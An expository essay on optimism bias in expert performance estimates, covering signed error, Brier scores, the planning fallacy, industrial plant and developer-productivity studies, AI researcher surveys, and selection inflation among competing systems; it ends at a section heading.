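# Optimism bias in expert estimates of achievable performance, and its effect on surveys of research fields

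## What experts are asked to estimate, and how their errors are measured

Optimism bias is a systematic error toward the outcome the estimator would count as success, such as a higher score or an earlier date. It matters in technical fields because funders, managers and governments often have to ask the people building a technology what it will be able to do. Those experts are asked several different questions, and the same person can be too hopeful on one and too cautious on another.

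Suppose an engineer enters a system in a contest scored from 0 to 100 and predicts that it will score 75. It scores 70, and the winner scores 81. She was five points too optimistic about her own system. If she also guessed 75 for the winning score, she was six points too pessimistic about the field. She can make both errors at once because the two scores are different quantities, and the best of many entrants scores far above the typical one.

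An own-system estimate is an expert's estimate of how well their own system, method or project will perform. A field-best forecast is a forecast of the best result that anyone in a field will reach by a given date. Surveys of researchers mostly ask for a field-best forecast in reverse, fixing the level of performance and asking for the year, such as the year in which some system will score 90 on a test. Proof that engineers overrate their own systems would therefore not prove that survey respondents name dates that are too early. Respondents might do so if they reason from their own projects to the whole field, but that would need separate evidence.

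### What "achievable" has to include

Achievable performance is the best score a system could reach on a stated task, with stated resources and by a stated date. Nobody can show that an estimate is wrong unless it specifies all three conditions. For example, an engineer whose system scored 70 in a contest might insist that 75 was achievable with another month, twice the computing power, or less background noise in the test recordings. The contest result could not refute her, because it shows only that the system could reach at least 70, not how well it could have done under other conditions. A fair check on her estimate therefore needs a narrower question, such as what the system will score on a particular test, under set limits, on a set day.

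"Task" here includes the test data and the scoring rule as well as the general job, because a system that transcribes newsreaders well may transcribe a family's dinner conversation poorly. The budget includes money, computing and people's time.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They told respondents to count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This wording fixes the resources and leaves respondents to estimate the date. Some of their task descriptions also set a measurable bar, such as beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The broadest milestone was machines that do every task "better and more cheaply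 than human workers", which makes price part of the definition. For this milestone, respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

In another survey of machine learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents instead gave dates by which a milestone would be "achieved and made public". Suppose that from 2028 a rich laboratory could build a laundry-folding robot within a year, but no laboratory starts until 2030, and the one that does announces its robot in 2031. Two respondents who both foresaw this would give dates three years apart if one was asked when the robot would be feasible (2028) and the other when it would be public (2031). The public date is easier to check afterwards because readers can look for an announcement, though a laboratory can keep a success secret. If nobody tried to build the robot, later readers have to judge for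 themselves whether it was feasible.

### Too high and too sure

People use "overconfidence" for several errors, one of which is easy to confuse with optimism. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) lists optimism bias separately from overconfidence bias. It defines optimism bias as the habit of making unrealistically hopeful estimates, and overconfidence bias as the tendency to overestimate one's own skill, accuracy and control. The two overlap, because an engineer who overrates her skill will probably overrate her system too.

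In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguish overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. A student who thinks she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. Overprecision is too much certainty in one's own beliefs, and it shows up as estimated ranges that are too narrow.

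All of these errors can appear in the contest. The engineer's 75 was an overestimate. If she also expected 75 to be the winning score, she expected at least to tie for first place but finished eleven points behind, which is overplacement. To test for overprecision, we would also need a range from her. Suppose she is 90% sure that her system will score between 60 and 90. Her best guess is still five points too high, but the result falls inside her range, so nothing suggests that the range was too narrow. A colleague who also guesses 75, but with a 90% range of 74 to 76, is too high and apparently too sure. Another colleague could be too sure and too pessimistic, guessing 66 with a 90% range of 65 to 67. One miss is only weak evidence that either colleague is too sure, because well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss one time in ten.

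Researchers often ask people a two-option question and then ask how sure they are of their answer. Moore and Healy also point out that, with this method, being too sure of the answer is the same thing as overestimating one's performance. The two errors are also hard to tell apart when someone asks the engineer only for the probability that her system will reach 75, because an answer of 80% may come from a best guess that is too high or a range that is too narrow. Asking for both a best guess and a range separates the two errors.

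### Signed error

The simplest measure of an error's direction is the signed error, which is the estimate minus the outcome. The engineer's signed error is 75 − 70 = +5 for her own system and 75 − 81 = −6 for her forecast of the winning score. For scores, a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. For quantities where less is better, a negative error does. For example, an engineer who expects a transcription system to get 8% of words wrong, and sees it get 10% wrong, has a signed error of −2 percentage points. Dates work the same way, because an optimistic estimate is too early.

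A single error of +5 is no evidence of bias, since she may have been unlucky that day. Bias is the average signed error over many estimates, and this average can be small even when the individual errors are large, because positive and negative errors cancel. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists that maintains a guide to checking forecasts, gives an example with ten temperature forecasts, some too warm and others too cold. Their mean signed error is only +0.8 degrees, but their average error ignoring sign is 2.8 degrees.

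The same problem arises in the contest. The engineer's errors of +5 and −6 average to −0.5, or almost no bias. Pooling experts' estimates for their own systems with their forecasts of the field's best result could therefore make them look nearly unbiased, even though they were wrong in opposite directions on two different questions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Experts often give probabilities instead of scores, and a single probability is hard to mark right or wrong. If an expert gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, 30% may still have been the right estimate. One can, however, check a collection of forecasts for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

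The usual single measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets it out, one codes each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, takes the difference between the forecast probability and that code, squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

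Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_t$ is the probability for event $t$ and $o_t$ is its outcome. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Suppose the engineer had made three forecasts before the contest:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our system will score at least 65 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Our system will score at least 75 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Some entrant will score above 80 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

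The squared differences add up to 1.14, so her Brier score is 0.38. Had she answered 0.5 every time, she would have scored 0.25, which is better. Her average probability was two thirds, and two of the three events happened, so she looks perfectly calibrated if we compare only the averages. This is because she was too optimistic about her own system and too pessimistic about everyone else's, and the errors cancelled out. Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone's calibration, but errors can cancel in the same way across three hundred. The Brier score measures the size of her errors but not their direction, since squaring removes the sign. Detecting optimism requires looking at the signed errors separately for questions about her own system and questions about other people's.

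A forecaster cannot improve her expected Brier score by exaggerating. If she believes the chance is $p$ and states $f$, her expected score is $p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $f = p$. An engineer who privately gives her system a 60% chance of reaching 75 can expect a score of 0.24 if she states 60%, and 0.40 if she claims to be certain. Few grant applications penalize exaggeration this way, so a figure that is too high may be a sincere mistake or a deliberate exaggeration. The signed error is the same either way.

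The score also needs a benchmark. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.) A benchmark is especially important for rare events. If one proposed breakthrough in fifty succeeds, a person who knows only that rate can answer 2% every time and score just under 0.02 on the modern scale, which looks excellent but requires no insight into any particular proposal.

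### Errors in dates

There are two common ways to ask when something will happen. In a fixed-probability question, respondents give the year in which the event reaches a given probability; Grace and colleagues used 10%, 50% and 90%. In a fixed-year question, respondents give the probability that the event will happen by a given year, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the same survey. Each respondent supplies three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves. They usually report a milestone's date as the year in which the average curve passes 50%. A perfectly consistent respondent would give the same curve under either wording.

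The signed error of a date forecast is the forecast year minus the actual year, so it can't be calculated until the milestone is reached. If researchers expect five milestones in 2030 and two are reached by the end of 2028, those two forecasts were too late. The other three have no signed error yet and may not have one until 2040. An analysis at the end of 2028 would find that every forecast with a known error was too late, even if the group's forecasts were much too early on the whole. Fixed-year questions avoid this problem because "by 2028" has an answer for all five milestones when 2028 ends, so the Brier score can include the milestones that were not reached as well as those that were.

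"Too early" and "too late" describe the error in a forecast without any guess about what the respondent hoped for. People commonly call a survey "optimistic" when its dates turn out too early, but that word implies that respondents want the advance. They probably do want a speech recogniser. This is less safe to assume for AI in general, because Grace and colleagues found disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A researcher who dreads a milestone and names a year that is too early has erred toward what she fears. Grace and colleagues use "net optimists" for people who think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, whatever year those people expect.

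### What contests and surveys are for

All these measures need an outcome that the estimator did not control. A team that publishes a score for its own system has often chosen the test, watched the score while adjusting the system, and decided that the result was worth publishing. An independent test removes most of those choices, because people who did not build the system evaluate it on data its builders have not seen. In a contest with hidden test data, the organisers withhold the data until the systems are final and score every entry by the same rule. If they publish the full ranking, readers can see the weak results as well as the strong ones. The engineer got both of the numbers she needed, 70 and 81, from one contest, on the same scale and on the same day. But the contest covers only one task, and if the strongest team does not enter, the winning score understates the best that the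 field can do.

An expectation survey asks members of a research community when or whether stated advances will happen. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers' guesses are worth having because they know the technology and have watched its past progress, though they may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors involved. Their answers should be considered alongside other imperfect evidence, such as extrapolated trends and forecasting markets. A survey also leaves a dated record of what a community believed. Forecasts about the 2040s can't be checked against outcomes yet, but short-range ones soon can be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint post with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, does this for an AI Digest survey on the year's progress.

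## How experts come to overestimate their own work

The engineer who predicted 75 and scored 70 may have planned as if everything would work, forgotten some of the parts that could fail, or based her estimate on her system's best performance in the laboratory. She may also have expected 70 all along and written 75 because she thought a grant committee would prefer it.

### Planning from the intended path

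Scientists and writers tend to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have missed many deadlines before. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) called this the planning fallacy and attributed it to planning from the details of the case at hand (the inside view) rather than from the record of similar cases (the outside view).

Suppose the engineer's system scores 68 in the laboratory, and she plans three improvements worth 2, 3 and 2 points. Her inside-view estimate is 75. If her past improvements delivered only about a third of the planned points, her outside-view estimate is a little over 70. Inside-view estimates tend to be too high because they are based on plans in which every step works.

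In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses for their best estimate of when they would submit. Those who submitted had expected to need 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and four more had still not submitted two semesters later. About 70% of the students missed the date they had given as their best estimate. Fewer than half met even the date they had predicted if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

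To see what people think about while predicting, the researchers had other students think aloud as they estimated when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the project, only 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience. The students could remember being late when asked, but they rarely brought it up themselves.

Buehler and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether ignoring the past causes the error, which recordings like these can't show. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. A control group only predicted when they would finish. Before making their predictions, a recall group described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then also worked out when they would finish the new assignment if they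 behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Connected the past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past did little unless students also connected it to the task, which removed the bias. This is good evidence that people neglect their record when they plan. But the individual predictions got no more accurate, because students now erred in both directions instead of one. It is also unclear how the exercise worked, since only about one in eight students in the third group mentioned past experience when they wrote down their thoughts.

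People seem to be overly optimistic mainly about their own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict when somebody else would finish a task, the students predicted later times than the actual ones.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that knowing a case in detail, or being deeply involved in it, makes it seem unique, so the record of other cases seems irrelevant. If so, the people who know a system best may be the most likely to overrate it. Consistent with this, Mohanani and colleagues report in their review of research on cognitive biases in software engineering that technical staff such as developers estimated web-development tasks more optimistically than managers did. This finding rests on a single study, and the review's table of causes lists project managers among the technical roles, so it is hard to say exactly which groups differed. Optimism also seems to depend on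 the task. In another study they cover, students on a software course were too optimistic about difficult tasks and too pessimistic about easy ones.

### Counting too few ways to fail

A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. Kahneman and Tversky used this example to show that a delay can be likely even when each possible problem is unlikely, because any one of them is enough to cause it.

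Suppose the engineer's system has ten parts, each of which works 95% of the time, and the system needs all ten. If the parts fail independently, the chance that everything works is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose a system works only if all ten of its parts work, and each part independently has a 95% chance of working. The system then has a $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ chance of working. An engineer who considers the parts one at a time may still feel confident, because each is likely to work. She may also overlook some parts. If she thinks of only five, she gets $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, which is 17 percentage points too high even though she judged each of the five correctly.

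The answer also depends on whether the failures share a cause. If one bad power supply accounts for every failure, all ten parts fail together and the system works 95% of the time. If no two parts ever fail at the same moment, it works only half the time. An engineer who says 90% could therefore be right, but she needs a reason to think the failures tend to happen at the same time.

Planners often know that something will go wrong and add a margin for it. Kahneman and Tversky thought these margins are usually too small, because people start from the figure in the plan and do not adjust it enough.

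Industrial plants make a good test because material passes through a series of steps, and one broken step can stop the whole series. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study for the US research institute RAND, used confidential data on 44 plants from 34 companies in the chemical, oil and minerals industries. Most of the plants used some technology that was new to commercial use. Companies planning a plant usually assumed that it would produce 85 to 95% of its designed output and lose the rest to maintenance. The study measured average output in months 7 to 12, leaving out the first six months because a new plant is still being adjusted then.

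The 43 plants with usable data averaged 72% of their design output. Twenty-two of them fell short of 85%, and nearly a quarter produced half or less. The companies permanently lowered the official capacity of many of these worst plants, and most reported losing money on them. The averages differed a great deal by type of plant:

| Plants | Number | Average output, % of design |
|---|---|---|
| No commercially new steps | 9 | 94 |
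| One or more new steps | 34 | 66 |
| Processing liquids or gases | 28 | 84 |
| Processing solids | 15 | 49 |

Plants built from proven steps performed about as well as planners usually assumed. The planners' mistake was to assume the same performance from plants that used new technology.

The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new (correlations of −0.67 and −0.51). This makes sense if one failed step stops the whole plant, because two unreliable steps can halt a long process as easily as a short one. Once Merrow and colleagues had counted the new steps, knowing the total number of steps didn't improve the prediction, which suggests that proven steps rarely failed. A planner can therefore avoid the worst of this error by counting only the parts of a plant that nobody has run before.

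Merrow and colleagues' full statistical model used four facts about each plant: the number of new steps, whether it processed solids, how hard its waste was to handle, and how much of the heat and material flow calculations were based on earlier plants instead of theory. Each new step was associated with a loss of about 10 percentage points of output when the other three facts were held fixed. Together, the four facts accounted for about 90% of the variation between plants. The model would probably do worse on other plants, because it was fitted to the same 43 plants used to measure its accuracy. Still, companies could know all four facts early in a project, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the shortfalls.

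Errors of this size can ruin a project. Merrow and colleagues calculated the oil price at which a hypothetical $1.6 billion plant built to make oil from shale would earn a 15% return. The price was under $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85% of design capacity, but more than $60 if it ran at 50%.

The study is limited as evidence about individual experts because it compares each plant's output with its design capacity and with an industry's customary assumption, not with what that plant's engineers privately expected. Design capacity is also an imperfect guide to expectations, because companies sometimes install oversized equipment on purpose.

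Estimates of energy savings show a similar gap. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) ran a randomised experiment with about 30,000 Michigan households on a US programme that insulates the homes of people on low incomes. The programme's engineering models projected more than three times the savings that the households made. The researchers found no evidence that insulated homes were noticeably warmer, so the gap probably didn't arise because people turned up the heating. Optimistic assumptions in a standard model can affect every estimate made with it, even if nobody is hopeful about any particular house.

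### Remembering the best run

Suppose the engineer has run her system ten times in the laboratory, with scores between 64 and 76 and an average of 70. The 76 is real, and it is natural to think of it as what the system can do when nothing interferes. But it is a poor prediction of the next run. Kahneman and Tversky point out that an exceptionally good result is usually followed by a more ordinary one, because luck contributed to it, and that people rarely allow for this when they predict. (The highest of several noisy scores overstates a system's quality even if nobody's memory is at fault, which is selection inflation.)

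The evidence that people dwell on their best runs is indirect. When Buehler and colleagues recorded students' thoughts, past successes came up more often than past problems, but both were rare. There is better evidence that people explain away their bad results. In the computer-assignment experiment, students who finished late rated the cause as more temporary (4.5 on a seven-point scale) than students who finished on time did (3.0). An engineer who reasons this way will blame the 64 on a faulty microphone and leave it out of her estimate. Many people in industry similarly blamed cost overruns on inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, but Merrow and colleagues found that none of these was a main cause.

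People can also give too much weight to their hopes and too little to their past results. The forum post *Others' predictions of your performance are usually more accurate* summarises experiments that the psychologists Helzer and Dunning published in 2012. In one, Cornell University students predicted their next exam grade less accurately than an anonymous fellow student who knew only their previous grade. In another, pairs of participants earned money for predicting each other's scores. They readily told their partner what score they were aiming for, but when they could ask the partner for one fact, most asked for a past score. When judging someone else, they apparently recognised that past scores are a better guide than hopes.

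A reader objected in a comment on the post that the fellow students had to take the outside view, because the experimenters had told them only a grade. They might have done worse if they had met the student and liked them. This is a fair objection to the idea that other people judge us better than we judge ourselves, but it doesn't change the more useful finding that a single past score was a better guide than everything the students knew about themselves.

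### Honest error or strategy

All of these causes can mislead someone who is trying to be accurate. A planner may also give a figure that he doesn't believe. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation. Suppose three laboratories compete for one grant. Two of them honestly promise a score of 72, and the third promises 80, which it doesn't expect to reach. If the funder can't check the promises and the winner faces no penalty for missing, the third gets the money, and the other two have a reason to exaggerate next year. Even if all three are honest, the funder will tend to pick whichever one has overestimated most.

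As the first section explained, the signed error can't separate a sincere mistake from a deliberate one, so we need other evidence. The most direct is a private estimate, such as an internal memo or a sealed forecast, that we can compare with the public one. A large gap between them suggests that the public estimate was deliberately skewed. We can also look at when estimates change. If a project's expected cost jumps soon after the government approves it, and nothing new has come to light, someone probably knew the higher figure beforehand. We can also pay people for accuracy and see whether the optimism goes away, or ask them again after the work is over, when exaggeration no longer brings in money.

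Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study would check their predictions against actual finishing times, and told others only that it was about student life. Both groups were equally over-optimistic, so a wish to look good to the researchers does not seem to explain the bias. The students also appeared to believe their predictions. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the predicted time, but only 37% of the projects were finished by then. Kahneman and Tversky report that people often underestimate time and cost even when they will be penalised for doing so.

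Brunnermeier (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, reviewed psychologists' experiments and reports that people misplan more when they have a reason to finish quickly and less when they have a reason to predict accurately. Those who misplanned more were not necessarily lying, because a reward for accuracy can make an honest person think harder about her estimate or work to finish on the day she named. Optimism that disappears when accuracy is rewarded could therefore have been honest error or lying, but optimism that persists is good evidence of honest error.

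In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, yet students kept naming dates that were too early even when they had nothing to sell. This weakens the argument that professionals whose estimates err in the same direction for decades must be doing it on purpose because honest planners would have learned.

The evidence for the RAND plants is mixed. Private companies paid for these plants and lost money when they failed, which suggests that the people who approved them believed the figures. An engineering department could still have exaggerated to win a budget from its head office. We would need the department's private estimates to find out.

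### Developers and their AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which software developers gave estimates both before and after the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

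The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them time, and put the reduction at 20%.

Less time is better here, so a negative error is optimistic. The error was −24 − 19 = −43 percentage points before the work and −39 after it. The interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but the forecast was too optimistic even if the true slowdown was 2%. As with the theses, the developers' estimates were good in another respect, because they could tell which tasks would take longer (forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6 in both conditions). They were wrong about how AI would change those times.

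The developers probably did not overstate the benefit of AI for strategic reasons. METR paid them $150 an hour, with no bonus for a high forecast, and they still believed after the work was done that AI had sped them up. They also acted on that belief, usually using the AI tools even though they could skip them on any task where they expected no help. Becker and colleagues think this optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, because developers who overrate a tool use it too much. Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why they kept using it and might also have made the work feel faster.

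Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict the result, and the outsiders were further off:

| Who estimated | Estimated change in time | Signed error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before | −24% | −43 |
| Developers, after | −20% | −39 |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | −57 |
| 34 economists | −39% | −58 |

The outsiders could earn up to $50 for accuracy, or $100 in about a third of cases. This was a weak incentive, because small errors barely reduced the payment, but it gave nobody a reason to exaggerate. The outsiders had no tasks of their own to plan and no past failures to explain away, so the planning fallacy can't account for their mistake. They may have relied on earlier published experiments, which had found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks rather than large, old projects the developers knew well. If so, they took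 the outside view, judging by the record of other cases, but chose cases that weren't similar enough for it to help.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which it began in August 2025 and reported in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, though the intervals include no effect.

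METR calls these data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The data therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI might help most. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably kept others away. Task times were also harder to measure, since some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before.

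The returning developers' 18% is close to the 20% that the first group wrongly reported in 2025. The first group was still wrong, because they were reporting on work they had already done with older tools, but the new result shows how quickly such figures can go out of date.

The developers were judging their own work, but they had not built the tools, so they were not strictly estimating the performance of their own system. Both studies measure how much a tool helps a person on certain tasks, not the best that an AI system could do. A tool can slow down an expert and still be very capable. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core code for tasks in some of these projects, while leaving out documentation and tests that the projects required.

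### Whether the optimism is a statistical artefact

Much of the best-known research on optimism uses a different method. Researchers ask people to compare their own chance of some event, such as a serious illness, with the average person's. Most say their risk is below average. This looks like proof of bias, since not everyone's risk can be below average.

The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected that perfectly rational people could produce the same result. Suppose 5% of people will get a disease and everyone somehow knows for certain whether they will be among them. The healthy 95% correctly say that their risk is below average. Now suppose they answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The healthy people's risk is 0% against an average of 5%, which is a small difference, so they answer −1. The others have a risk of 100% and answer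 +3, the highest number available. The average answer is

$$0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 3 = -0.8$$

The group looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. On the true risks, 95% of people are 5 points below the average and 5% are 95 points above it, so the differences cancel exactly. But the scale cuts off the large differences, so the answers don't cancel. Small samples make the problem worse, because a random group of 20 people has a 36% chance of including nobody who will get the disease, and then all 20 can truthfully say that their risk is below average.

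Most experts in a field can be right to rate their own work above the field's average, because a few very poor results can pull the average down. Suppose nine systems in a contest score 72 and one breaks down and scores 20. The average is 66.8, so nine of the ten teams could correctly predict that their system would beat it. A survey in which most engineers rate their own system above average is therefore weak evidence of optimism bias.

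The objection does not apply to evidence that compares people's estimates with their own results. A student who predicts 34 days and takes 56 was wrong regardless of how long other students took, and the comparison uses no rating scale. The same is true of the developers, who expected to save time on their own tasks but were slower. Nor does the objection apply to the RAND and Michigan results, which compare estimates with measured output and energy use.

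Only 30% of the thesis students finished by the date they predicted. If each had named a date she was equally likely to meet or miss, about half would have finished on time. A few enormous overruns could account for the students' average error, because they can pull an average far above a sensible guess for a typical project, but they would not explain why so few students finished on time.

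## How picking the best result inflates an estimate

Picking the best result can make an estimate too high even if nobody is hopeful, forgetful or dishonest. The engineer's ten laboratory runs averaged 70, and the best scored 76. Suppose her system's true average is 70 and its scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4 points. The best of ten runs will then score about 76 on average, so selection inflation alone can account for the six extra points.

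### Quality plus noise

We can write the observed score of system $i$ as

$$x_i = \theta_i + e_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's true quality, meaning its average score over infinitely many tests of the same kind, and $e_i$ is noise that averages zero, including luck in which cases end up in the test. A system's score is right on average if we pick the system before the test, but too high on average if we pick it because it scored highest, since good luck helps a system come top.

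Suppose all $m$ systems are equally good and their noise is independent. The highest score is below some value $v$ only if every score is below it. If a single score is below $v$ with probability $F(v)$, then

$$P(\text{highest score} < v) = F(v)^m$$

This probability shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that try to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 classifiers, the chance that at least one does is 18%. Anyone who saw only that classifier's result might think it could predict coin flips.

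If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the average inflation depends only on the number of systems and the standard deviation of the noise:

| Equally good systems | Average inflation, in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

### A thousand equal classifiers

In their main example, Møllersen and Holsbø imagine 1,000 independent classifiers that are each truly 90% accurate, and test them on 3,000 cases. The standard deviation of one classifier's score, also called its standard error, is

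$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{3000}} \approx 0.0055$$

or 0.55 percentage points. The expected top score is therefore about 90 + 3.24 × 0.55 ≈ 91.8%. The normal curve is only an approximation here, and the exact calculation gives 91.7%. The winner gets about 52 more cases right than its true accuracy would predict, and on 3,000 new cases we should expect it to score 90%.

The usual error bars do not account for this inflation. A standard 95% confidence interval around a score of 91.7% runs from about 90.7% to 92.7%, which excludes the true value. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) describes the same problem for the best policy in a randomised trial and the best-performing investment strategy, where conventional estimates are biased and conventional confidence intervals are unreliable.

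Inflated top scores also hide real progress. Suppose a new classifier has a true accuracy of 91.1%, which is better than all 1,000 existing classifiers by a margin that researchers would normally call statistically significant. Møllersen and Holsbø calculate that it has only a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score of those 1,000. A field that accepts only record-breaking scores as progress would therefore usually reject it.

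A larger test set reduces the inflation because each score is less noisy. With 1,000 classifiers, the expected top score is 92.9% on 1,000 cases, 91.7% on 3,000 and 91.0% on 10,000. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many cases, since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. The number of classifiers matters less once it is large. On 3,000 cases, going from 100 classifiers to 5,000 raises the expected top score only from 91.4% to 92.0%.

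A large test set can also contain very little evidence about how well a classifier detects a disease if few of the patients have it. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated a test set of 3,000 patients, 51 of whom had the disease. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random sick patient a higher risk score than a random healthy one. Their classifiers all had a true AUC of 0.90, but the best observed AUC averaged 0.956.

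### Shared mistakes and unequal quality

Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, because their builders use similar methods and train them on the same data. If all 1,000 made exactly the same mistakes, they would all get the same score, so picking the highest would not inflate the estimate. That score could still be too high or too low, because the test could be unusually easy or hard for all of them.

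In most contests, the classifiers are neither fully independent nor in full agreement. Møllersen and Holsbø used earlier measurements of how often leading image classifiers agree to set a realistic correlation of 0.36 between any two classifiers. This reduced the expected top score in their example from 91.7% to 91.4%. They suggest that selection may therefore inflate top scores more in young fields, where teams try very different methods, than in mature ones.

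Differences in true quality also reduce the inflation, because weaker systems rarely get the top score by chance. When true accuracies were spread evenly from 87.5% to 90%, the expected top score was 91.3%. Adding the correlation lowered it to 91.0%, about one point above the best classifier's true accuracy.

### Choosing among projects

The same thing happens when a funder or manager chooses the project with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

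In the previous section, three laboratories competed for one grant. Suppose all three systems would score 72, and each laboratory makes an honest forecast with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the three forecasts will average 72 + 0.85 × 4 = 75.4. If the funder always picks the highest forecast, the winners will fall short of their forecasts by 3.4 points on average. The funder may conclude that laboratories exaggerate, even though all the applicants' forecasts were right on average.

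Anyone who studies optimism by looking only at funded projects may mistake the effect of selection for optimism. One solution is to also check the forecasts of rejected applicants who build their systems anyway. Across all applicants, the errors will average zero if selection is the only cause, but the forecasts will be too high on average if the applicants are optimistic.

Selection may also explain part of the shortfall in RAND's study of industrial plants. Companies presumably built the plants with the best forecasts. Forecasts for new technology are probably noisier than forecasts for proven technology, so selection alone would make the plants using new technology fall further short of their forecasts. We can't tell how much selection contributed, because the study covers only plants that companies built.

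Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any number of projects and any pattern of noise. Let $c$ be the project we choose and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$x_c - \theta_c \;\ge\; x_c - \theta_b \;\ge\; x_b - \theta_b$$

The first step holds because no project is truly better than $b$, and the second holds because we chose the project with the highest estimate. The quantity on the right is the error in an unbiased estimate, which averages zero, so the winner's error, on the left, averages zero or more.

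The middle quantity compares the top estimate with the true quality of the best project, which may not be the one we chose. Møllersen and Holsbø, who study this gap, argue that a field's "state of the art" should mean the expected performance of its best classifier, but that people usually report the best observed performance, which is higher on average. We can estimate how good the best classifier is without knowing which one it is.

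Smith and Winkler studied how far the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate on average. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, their paper gave this expected disappointment as 0.22 standard deviations, but *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54. They attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation. The old figure equals the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option. The expected disappointment is larger because the highest estimate belongs to one of the two worse options 27% of the time. Someone should therefore subtract 0.54 from the highest estimate to predict the chosen option's value, but only 0.22 to estimate the best option's value.

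### How much of the lead is real

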